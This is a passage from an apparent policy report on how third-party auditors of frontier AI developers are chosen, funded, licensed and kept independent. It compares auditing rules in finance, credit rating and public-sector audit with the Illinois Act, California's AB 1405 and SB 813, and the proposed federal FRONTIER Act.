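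In 2023 South Korea's Financial Services Commission considered extending companies' free choice of auditor from six years to nine, or cutting designation from three years to two. It kept the existing cycle, as Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* had predicted. In 2024 it offered companies with especially good audit governance a three-year deferral of designation. The deferral rewards companies for strengthening their audit committees, but it also lets some of them keep their chosen auditor longer.

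### England's late council audits

In England, an independent body appoints the auditors of nearly all local councils and sets the fees, yet the audits fell years behind. The Audit Commission, a public body, made the appointments until 2015, and then Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a non-profit company set up by the councils' national association, took over. Councils join PSAA's scheme by choice and can appoint their own auditors instead.

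PSAA bought audits in bulk from a few accounting firms, and its contracts for the 2018/19 accounts onwards cut the standard fees by 23%. Meanwhile, the work was growing, because regulators wanted more checks on the value of councils' property and pensions, and some councils produced poor accounts. In 2020 Tony Redmond, who led a government-commissioned review, concluded that fees were at least 25% below what the work required and warned that too few auditors had experience of local government.

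Only 9% of the audits for 2020/21 met their deadline, and only 1% of those for 2022/23. By September 2023 the backlog had passed 900 audits. The government then set final dates by which auditors had to issue an opinion, whether or not they had finished. Many issued a "disclaimer", which states that the auditor couldn't obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion. This formally cleared the backlog, but residents still didn't know whether the accounts with disclaimers were right.

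The backlog shows that an appointing body can fail by driving fees too low. PSAA later warned councils that fees under its next contracts would rise by about 150%. The backlog is not evidence that councils should choose their own auditors, because they would have been hiring from the same small group of firms. In December 2024 the government announced a new Local Audit Office, which would take over the appointments and could eventually employ some auditors itself.

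### The quality of audits that clients buy

For comparison, organisations that need a US Single Audit hire their own auditors. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, a body of federal inspectors general, measured the quality of these audits in its *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (2007). It drew a random sample of 208 from the 38,523 audits submitted in the year to March 2004, and reviewers examined the auditors' files on federal spending.

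| | Large audits ($50 million or more in federal awards) | Other audits ($500,000 to $50 million) | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number submitted | 852 | 37,671 | 38,523 |
| Number reviewed | 96 | 112 | 208 |
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

The figures for all audits are estimates adjusted for the much larger number of small audits. The results look better when measured by money, because the acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal award money in the sample. This is somewhat reassuring for grants, where the possible loss depends on the size of the award.

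The most common faults were basic. In an estimated 59.6% of audits, the files lacked evidence of compliance testing for at least some of the rules that applied. Some auditors may have done the tests without recording them, but a reviewer can't rely on unrecorded tests.

The study doesn't prove that client choice caused the poor work, because it had no comparison group of auditors assigned by someone else. The council thought a lack of professional care played a part in most of the deficiencies. It recommended better training, clearer standards and stronger penalties for bad auditors, but not a different way of choosing them.

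Reviewers accepted 13 of the 14 audits by government auditors in the sample, compared with 101 of the 193 by private accountants. But 14 is a small number, and the two groups may have audited different kinds of organisation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress in its October 2007 testimony, *Single Audit Quality*, that poor audit quality had been a concern since the Single Audit Act passed in 1984. The federal government was badly placed to fix the problem. In a 2009 review, GAO found that no federal body was responsible for monitoring how well agencies carried out the audit requirements. Federal grant rules have since called for a study of audit quality about every six years.

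### Insurers and assigned rating agencies

After the Enron scandal, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed another way to change who pays the auditor. Under his "financial statement insurance", a company would buy a policy that compensated shareholders for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer would examine the company and quote a premium and a maximum payout, and the company would publish both. The insurer would then hire and pay the auditor. If the auditor gave a clean opinion, the policy would take effect.

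The insurer would want an honest audit because it would have to pay for the mistakes. A company with questionable accounts would face a high premium or get little cover, and investors could see the premium and the amount of cover before buying its shares.

The scheme needed several groups to act together, and none had a strong reason to act first. Insurers would have had few past claims to help them price this new kind of risk, and one large fraud could have cost an insurer billions. Companies already had to pay for an audit, and a high premium would have drawn attention to their weaknesses. Congress would also have had to take the power to appoint the auditor away from listed companies' audit committees, or let the insurer's auditor work alongside the official one.

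Insurance would be harder still for frontier AI, because the largest losses would exceed what any insurer could pay.

The other proposal concerned credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuer of a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

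In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have created a board to assign a credit rating agency to each new security of this kind. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead told the SEC to study the idea. SEC staff published their study in 2012 and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013, but it never set up an assignment system.

Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve its methods, and that investors might take an assigned rating as the government's own. The first objection is serious if the board ignores past accuracy, but giving more work to agencies with better records would keep the incentive, as Gujarat's bonus did. However, a rating can take years to prove wrong, and the board would have had to judge the agencies before then.

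### What someone could recheck in an AI audit

Gujarat's system worked partly because a second team could take the same measurement in the same place a few days later. Some parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. If a developer promised to run 200 biology questions on every new model, a second auditor can look for the test logs and run the questions again on a saved copy. The law would have to make the developer keep the exact version that was tested, because a later update could change the score.

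Other facts are harder to recheck. Engineers may fix a security weakness within hours of the first auditor finding it, so a second team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the first was wrong. Rechecking security would need records from the time of the first audit, such as access logs and screenshots.

Judgements of adequacy can't be checked this way. Suppose one auditor concludes that a developer's limit of 60% on a weapons test is too high, and a second considers it reasonable. Accountants could consult detailed standards developed over decades, but AI auditors have no settled standard that would show who is right. If the first auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with the second, the first would have a reason to guess the second's opinion and report that instead of its own. Bonuses for accuracy should therefore cover only facts, such as whether the developer ran a test and what the score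 was.

Rechecks also need a second group of experts who are independent of the first. The Gujarat researchers warned that the colleges might collude with auditors if the scheme ran for longer. The danger is greater in AI, where qualified auditors are few and many have worked together. A government testing institute could repeat some of the work, provided its ministry had no interest in the result.

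### A trial with six developers

Six frontier developers are too few to repeat the Gujarat experiment. If three of them, picked at random, were assigned auditors and the other three chose their own, there would be 20 ways to pick the three. Even if all three assigned auditors reported more faults than any of the chosen ones, that would happen by chance one time in 20, because the three developers with the most faults might be the ones picked.

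A regulator could learn more by randomly selecting audit findings to recheck, instead of selecting companies. Suppose each auditor checks 30 factual commitments, and the regulator has a second team repeat six of those checks, the same 20% as in Gujarat. If the auditor has wrongly passed five of the 30 commitments, the second team has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of them. If the auditor has wrongly passed only one, the chance is 20%. Six developers would give the regulator 36 rechecks a year, enough to expose widespread carelessness but not to rank the auditors precisely.

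With so few companies, assigning auditors is easy to try. A regulator could draw each developer's auditor by lot from three or four firms that had passed security checks, after removing any with a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a complicated client, so three years would be sensible for a frontier developer. The auditor could then apply what it learned in the first audit to the next two.

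The regulator should also set the fee before the draw and pay it from a levy on developers. If the fee were negotiable, the auditor could demand too much, which South Korean companies complain about. If it were set too low, the auditor might cut corners or fall behind, as in England. Nobody yet knows how many hours a good frontier audit takes, so the regulator could pay for documented hours in the first year, up to a limit, and fix a price after that.

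A more cautious legislature could borrow South Korea's alternation with a shorter cycle. The developer would choose its auditor for two years and the regulator would choose for the third. The developer's auditor would know from the start that an auditor chosen by the regulator was going to read its files. But the developer might release several new models during the two years when it chooses, so the regulator would need the power to order a recheck in those years too.

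## Rules against conflicts of interest

A regulator that draws auditors by lot must still decide which firms can enter the draw. A firm that owns shares in a developer has a reason to be lenient, whoever appointed it. Accounting law restricts share ownership and five other sources of conflict: depending on one client's fees, selling the client other services, staff moving between auditor and client, reviewing one's own work, and auditing the same client for many years. The AI texts cover only some of these, mostly in general terms.

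### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by about $586 million since 1997. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had many ties to Enron. It had audited Enron since the 1980s. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. For some years Andersen had also run Enron's internal audit, the checks a company makes on itself, so its auditors were relying partly on their colleagues' work. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the Enron account.

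Enron paid Andersen $52 million, which was under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so a limit on one client's share of fees would not have drawn attention to it. But Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner in charge.

A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

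No one can tell from a single scandal which of an auditor's ties to its client caused the harm. Congress tightened the rules on several of these ties at once in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the SEC put the changes into Rule 2-01, which sets out when an auditor counts as independent. The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgement.

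### Ownership

Rule 2-01 bars an audit firm, the members of its audit team and their immediate families from holding any shares in a client. The client may not invest in the audit firm either. The rule does allow small holdings through a diversified fund.

Because the ban on owning shares in clients is so strict, few auditors own any, so researchers have little direct evidence of what the ban prevents. They have better evidence that firms find it hard to enforce. In January 2000 the SEC released a consultant's report that counted 8,064 violations of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, including many investments in clients. Nearly half of the firm's partners had reported at least one.

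Auditors may also favour a client even when they own no shares in it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the same accounting decisions. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. No money depended on their answers, so a ban on owning shares in clients probably removes only part of the bias.

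### Dependence on one client's fees

Under EU Regulation 537/2014, an auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must tell the client's audit committee if that client provides more than 15% of the auditor's total fees for three consecutive years. They must discuss safeguards, and the committee considers whether a second auditor should review the work before the first one signs. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue, for at most two more years. The SEC's rule has no such threshold.

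In *Does Size Matter?* (2001), Reynolds and Francis studied individual offices of the five biggest US audit firms, because a client can matter much more to one office than to the whole firm. They found no sign that offices favoured their largest clients. If anything, auditors treated them more strictly, perhaps because a failed audit of a large company does more harm to a firm's reputation. This may not hold for a specialist AI audit firm with two clients, because it has less other business to lose.

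### Other services and reviewing one's own work

Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors of listed companies from selling those companies certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. Many of these would leave auditors checking their own work. An auditor that designed a company's payment system, for example, would be reluctant to report that the system lets staff approve their own expenses. The company's audit committee must approve any other services, such as tax advice, in advance.

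The EU bans a similar list of services and also limits what an auditor can earn from permitted ones. Once an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three consecutive years, its fees for them cannot exceed 70% of its average audit fee over those years. If the audit fee averaged €2 million, the limit is €1.4 million.

Studies disagree about how much harm these services do. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that relied more on their auditor for other services showed more signs of adjusted profits, such as more often just meeting or slightly beating analysts' forecasts. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. It found no consistent link between corrections and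 fees for system design or internal audit, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice made fewer corrections, possibly because the auditor understood their business better.

The argument against auditors reviewing their own work is stronger for AI than these averages suggest. A consultancy that writes a developer's safety framework and then audits compliance with it will be reluctant to report that the framework is too vague to follow.

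### Staff who change sides

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or head of finance worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. EU law makes the lead partner wait two years before taking a senior post at a listed client. Rule 2-01 bars people who leave a client for its auditor from working on any audit that covers their time at the client.

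The evidence on auditors who take jobs with their clients is also mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director relied more on unusual accounting adjustments. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no evidence that companies that hired finance executives from their auditor reported less reliable profits than others. Neither study could detect cases in which an auditor softened a report in the hope of a job but was never hired.

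### Long tenure

An auditor that stays for many years may become too trusting of a client, but a new auditor doesn't yet know where to look. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must be replaced after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. The EU requires companies to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms jointly. The old firm then cannot audit the company again for four years.

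The case for requiring companies to change audit firms is weak. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that long tenure increased it. Italy has required listed companies to change firms since the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that Italian companies' reported profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later. The old firm's fees were also 7% higher than normal in its final year.

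Changing the audit partner looks more useful. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data and found that auditors made more corrections to companies' draft accounts in the year before a partner had to leave and in the successor's first year. The departing partner presumably expected someone else to read the files soon, and the successor was seeing them for the first time.

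None of the three AI texts discussed below limits how long an auditor can work for the same developer. While so few firms can examine a frontier developer, the American five-year limit on the lead auditor is the best rule to copy, perhaps shortened to three years. A ten-year limit on the audit firm would not affect anyone in Illinois until 2038.

### What counts as a financial interest in Illinois

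The Illinois Act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", but doesn't define the phrase. The phrase can't include the audit fee, because the Act allows the developer to pay it. It clearly includes shares that either party owns in the other, but other ties are harder to classify.

Suppose a developer pays a firm $3 million to test a model in 2027 and hires the same firm as its auditor in 2028. Once the developer has paid, the firm has no obvious remaining interest in the developer. But the firm may have to judge its own work. The developer's framework must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework. The Act has no rule against such self-review.

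A developer may give an evaluator free access to its models, including computing that would otherwise cost the evaluator hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that free access and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Free access is a financial benefit in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't give the evaluator an interest in the company like a shareholder's, so a court could rule either way on whether it counts as a financial interest. The legislature could let the developer supply whatever the audit needs but ban free computing for the auditor's other research.

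If an investor who owns 8% of a developer gives a nonprofit auditor $5 million, half the auditor's annual budget, the ban doesn't seem to apply, because the investor is neither the developer nor the auditor. Yet this auditor has more reason to please the developer's owners than one that holds $500 of the developer's shares. The ban also names only the developer, not its affiliates, so it is unclear whether an auditor could hold shares in the developer's parent company.

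**Shares held by staff.** Suppose an engineer on the audit team used to work for the developer and still has $2 million of its shares. The "third party" that the developer retains is the audit firm, which owns no shares in the developer. The Act requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the personnel involved, which suggests that the legislature expected some staff to have conflicts and chose to publicise them. Under Rule 2-01, the engineer's shares would disqualify the whole firm.

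A lawyer could argue for a stricter reading in all four cases, because the Act requires audits to be "independent" and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and accountants' standards include independence rules. But a developer choosing an auditor in 2028 shouldn't have to guess whether a court would apply those rules. The legislature could settle the question by listing the ties it means to ban.

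### California's broader test

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a register of AI auditors and sets independence rules for them. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that a reasonable person would expect to compromise its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie.

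This test could cover all four of the Illinois examples, including the investor's grant. But it is vague, so one auditor might refuse $50,000 of free computing while another accepts $2 million, each believing it has followed the law. The state agency that runs the register can adopt more detailed standards, and a dollar limit on gifts would be a good start.

Three narrower rules are easier to apply:

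- an auditor may not evaluate a system, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee;
- nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while the audit is under way;
- a firm may not assign someone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the matters under audit.

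The first of these would stop the firm that ran a developer's biology tests from auditing whether those tests were adequate, but not from auditing the developer's defences against theft, unless some other tie impaired its objectivity.

Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer in the 12 months after auditing it, but legislators dropped that rule. An auditor can now sign a favourable report and start job talks with the developer days later, provided there were no talks before. A year's wait would have made audit work less attractive to people whose skills developers also want, but the legislature could have limited the rule to the lead auditor, who has the most influence over the conclusions.

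Licensed accountants and their firms don't have to follow this list if they comply with the professional code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and related standards. This spares them from following two overlapping sets of rules, but two firms doing the same job may work under different rules.

The law covers only audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law", meaning California's, and California doesn't require frontier developers to be audited. If a developer hired a firm to check its compliance with SB 53, these rules would probably apply from 2029, but they would not apply to an audit that covered only the Illinois Act.

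### Independence from the AI industry

The FRONTIER Act would set different standards for its two kinds of auditor. For compliance audits, the July text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan copies the Illinois ban on financial interests, which leaves that term undefined. To get a licence, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would have to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" as a whole, and it could lose the licence if a material change compromised that independence.

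The stricter standard would cover a conflict of interest that Illinois allows. Suppose a developer owns 20% of an audit firm that audits its main rival. Illinois allows the audit because the firm has no financial interest in the rival, but the firm might be unfairly harsh or pass on the rival's secrets. An IVO with the same owner would struggle to show that it was independent of the industry.

A strict reading of the standard, though, would exclude every IVO, because very large developers would choose and pay their IVOs. An IVO that did no other work would get all its income from the AI industry. The bill leaves this problem to the Commerce Department, which would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules, and the lead assessor would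 certify in every report that the IVO had no conflicts as the regulations define them.

The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress each year on how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence. This is a useful safeguard, because officials who license a firm may not want to admit that they chose badly. But by the time a report led Congress to change the law, the same IVO might have approved several generations of models.

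### What evaluators say about pressure

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that developers have considerable power over the terms of evaluations, and that an evaluator may hold back a finding for fear of losing access to future models.

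These accounts come from people who know the work, though they don't prove that anyone has softened a report. The pressure they describe applies to unpaid evaluators as well as paid ones.

Developers' bargaining power also affects how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end got four business days. Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest would miss things in that time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

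### The evaluators' letter and AEF-1

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, an association of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum published its own terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter's signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators.

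The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations they embed. Evaluators should control what they write, and should disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. Each company should embed more than one organisation and let them disagree publicly. These organisations should be able to talk to the company's board without managers filtering what they say. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when an evaluator's conclusions are unflattering.

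The ban on other business would exclude many large consultancies. Some of the signatories compete with them for this work and so have a commercial reason to support the ban. The ban is still sensible, since Sarbanes-Oxley also restricts auditors' consulting to prevent conflicts of interest.

The letter cites AEF-1, which the Forum also wrote, as an example of how to standardise such terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. AEF-1 asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can answer no.

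He gives a recent example in which one of the people who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the AEF-1 checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. His evidence seems to be METR's own disclosures, so METR was not hiding the talks. But AEF-1 didn't require METR to remove the evaluator. AB 1405's ban on job talks would have required this if the law had been in force and covered that kind of assessment.

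Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. He concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Science and medicine have older conflict-of-interest rules than AEF-1. The journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Two American heart associations let a guideline panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion, but not vote on the related recommendations. An audit firm could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest explain a technical point to the team, but not take part in drawing the conclusions.

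### Working with a small pool of experts

Brundage and colleagues want AI audits to adopt most of the safeguards used in accounting: public registers of conflicts, limits on the other services auditors can provide, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also accept that strict rules could leave too few people to do the work, because many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that employed them.

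One proposed compromise varies the rules by role. Lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, while other team members could keep their shares if they disclose them. A recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. For example, an engineer who left six months ago could explain how the developer's training logs are organised, while someone else judges whether the company followed its framework.

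The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor with a conflict of interest does all the real work. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, as Illinois does. A signature helps only if the signer has checked the evidence, so the audit report should also list who did each part of the work.

Someone who leaves a listed company can sell their shares the same day, but a former employee of a private laboratory may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. A developer could therefore keep a critic off the audit by delaying the sale. The law could let such a person transfer the shares to an independent trustee, who would sell them at the first opportunity. Until the sale, the auditor would still gain from a rise in the share price, so this arrangement would suit junior staff better than lead auditors.

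### Too few clients

If an auditor has *n* clients that pay equal fees, each provides 1/*n* of the auditor's income. With six clients, each provides 16.7%, which is above the EU's 15% warning level. With seven, each provides 14.3%. To keep every client below 10%, the auditor would need eleven clients.

There may be fewer than seven frontier developers to audit. If an audit mandate covered six that paid equal fees, a firm that audited all of them and did no other work would still get more than 15% of its income from each. If three firms audited two developers each, each client would provide half of its auditor's income.

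The auditor would need other income to get below the warning level. At the table's assumed price of $2 million per audit, the auditor's total income must be more than $13.3 million.

| Frontier developers audited | Share of income from each, with no other work | Other income needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $11.3 million |
| 2 | 50% | $9.3 million |
| 3 | 33.3% | $7.3 million |
| 6 | 16.7% | $1.3 million |

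This income must come from someone else, because the EU test counts everything a client pays, including fees for other services. Unequal fees make the problem worse. If one developer pays $5 million and five others pay $1 million each, the first provides half the total.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors of frontier developers may be unable to meet the usual limits of 10% or 15% on the share of revenue from one client, and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A better approach would be to keep 15% as a warning, as the EU does, and increase the checks as dependence grows. Above 15%, the auditor would disclose the figure in its report. Above 30%, a second firm would have to review the work before the auditor signed. This would let small specialists enter the market while acknowledging that they could not easily afford to lose a client.

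### Diversified firms, public funding and pooled fees

A large accounting or consulting firm could lose a $2 million audit with little effect on its revenue. But it got so large by selling many services, and the developer may be buying some of them or helping to sell them, as with Anthropic and Accenture. Such a firm would easily meet a limit on fee dependence, as Andersen would have. Lawmakers who want diversified firms to do the audits should therefore ban most other business between the firm and the developer, and measure fee dependence for the office or team that does the audit as well as for the whole firm.

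Public funding could make small specialists less dependent on any one developer. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and gets $7 million from the government and $1 million from each of three developers. If one developer withdrew, the nonprofit would lose 10% of its budget, instead of the third it would lose if the three developers funded it equally without government money. A grant fixed for five years would protect it better than one renewed annually, because officials who disliked a report would have to wait longer to cut its funding.

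Private donations can also fund audits, but the donor may have its own conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Auditors should have to name any donor that provides a substantial part of their income and say whether the donor has invested in a developer.

The remaining option is to pool the fees, though Illinois still lets developers pay their own auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that would pay the evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run pools and industry levies among several alternatives to having the client pay. They don't choose among them because there is so little evidence, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end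 of the year.

Pooling audit fees works only if developers also cannot choose their own auditors, because they could still replace a strict one. Developers must also be unable to leave the fund or control its board, or they could jointly cut the fees of strict auditors.

Any 15% limit on an auditor's income should apply to the share it earns from examining each developer, whoever pays. An auditor paid by a fund might get all its income from that fund, but this is acceptable if the fund gains nothing from a clean report.

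However auditors are paid, they may still hope for a job at the developer or early access to its next model. A waiting period before auditors can work for a developer they have audited can address the conflict over jobs. Lawmakers could also give the appointed auditor a legal right to access the models it needs, so that a developer couldn't withhold them after a bad report.

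## Licensing auditors and finding enough of them

A firm with no conflicts of interest may still not understand frontier models well enough to audit an AI developer. A mandate needs some test of competence, but a strict test could leave developers with nobody to hire. American lawmakers have taken three approaches. Illinois describes what makes an auditor competent and leaves each developer to find one, California will keep a public register of auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require a federal licence for the auditors with the hardest job.

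### The open standard in Illinois

Illinois requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including work with experts in frontier model safety, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". The developer decides whether a firm meets these requirements. James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that the Illinois Act provides no licence, certification, registry or disciplinary board. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from a formal profession, but they describe the Act correctly.

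The bill originally set even fewer limits on who could audit. At a committee hearing in May 2026, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, CNHI reports. Legislators then added the competence rule in amendments that drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the nonprofit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and Anthropic, which will itself have to hire an auditor.

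An auditor now needs some record of working with safety experts, but a small consultancy that once hired one for a month could claim to have that record. The Attorney General might argue that an audit by an incompetent auditor doesn't meet the Act's requirements, but probably only after reading the report.

The reference to auditing standards is also awkward, because American accountants use that phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements and have separate standards for reports on other subjects, such as computer security. The FRONTIER Act's clause on compliance audits refers instead to "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". A specialist evaluator with no accountants on its staff could more easily meet that requirement.

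### California's register

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq, a firm registers by providing its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards.

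The registration requirements don't test competence. A firm can apparently register even if it states that it has no certifications. Someone unqualified could probably join the register by writing a plausible procedure and paying the annual fee.

The register is more useful after an audit has gone wrong. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, as CalMatters explains. But a developer that received a lenient report has no reason to complain about it, and outsiders rarely see enough to know that it was lenient. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring-software law and received two in about two years. Complaints are most likely to come from people who work for the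 auditor, so it helps that AB 1405 bars registered auditors from punishing whistleblowers on their staff.

### California's voluntary designation

Newsom signed a companion law on the same day. It lets the state designate firms as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the methods and metrics for doing so (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, its funding and any changes in how it is run. Designation is an optional mark of quality, since developers don't have to hire an IVO and registered auditors don't have to become one.

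An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to hire a designated body. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The change protects victims, because the presumption would have made a lenient certificate very valuable to developers. It also gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, so fewer firms may try to become one.

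The state must also let firms reuse reports they prepared for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives the example of SOC 2, a common audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Reusing a SOC 2 report would save money on a review of passwords and access rights, but it would provide almost no evidence of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Someone will have to compare the old report with the new requirements, and the savings will depend on how strictly they do it.

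### The September executive order

On 18 September 2026, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency must now publish its criteria for designating IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

The new date for opening the register is less certain, because Mondaq's summary of the order gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. December seems more likely, because Newsom said the order moved oversight of AI auditors forward "by a full year" (The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*), and the deadline in AB 1405 is 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so registration will be optional for about a year.

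The order also asked for expert advice on stronger laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), the proposals include:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier company to carry out regular audits and evaluations;
- having the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments verified against standards that an IVO considers adequate;
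- requiring an emergency shutoff for frontier models, which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis;
- widening incident reporting to cover loss of control.

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September (Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026)). One of them, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had already proposed that governments license private regulators for AI, an approach close to the IVO model. The advisers' recommendations were due on 16 November (CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026)). It is unclear whether they met that deadline.

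If California adopted the first two proposals, its voluntary designation would become a compulsory licence for this work. The second proposal would also let a private body both choose the standard and apply it. The state could accept that only if it examined applicants much more closely than it examines firms that join the register.

### The federal licence

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, goes furthest in checking competence. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would license the IVOs that assess very large developers. Each applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, how it will keep its methods up to date, which subcontractors it will hire, and the technical qualifications of everyone involved. The Under Secretary could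 grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses are acceptably safe.

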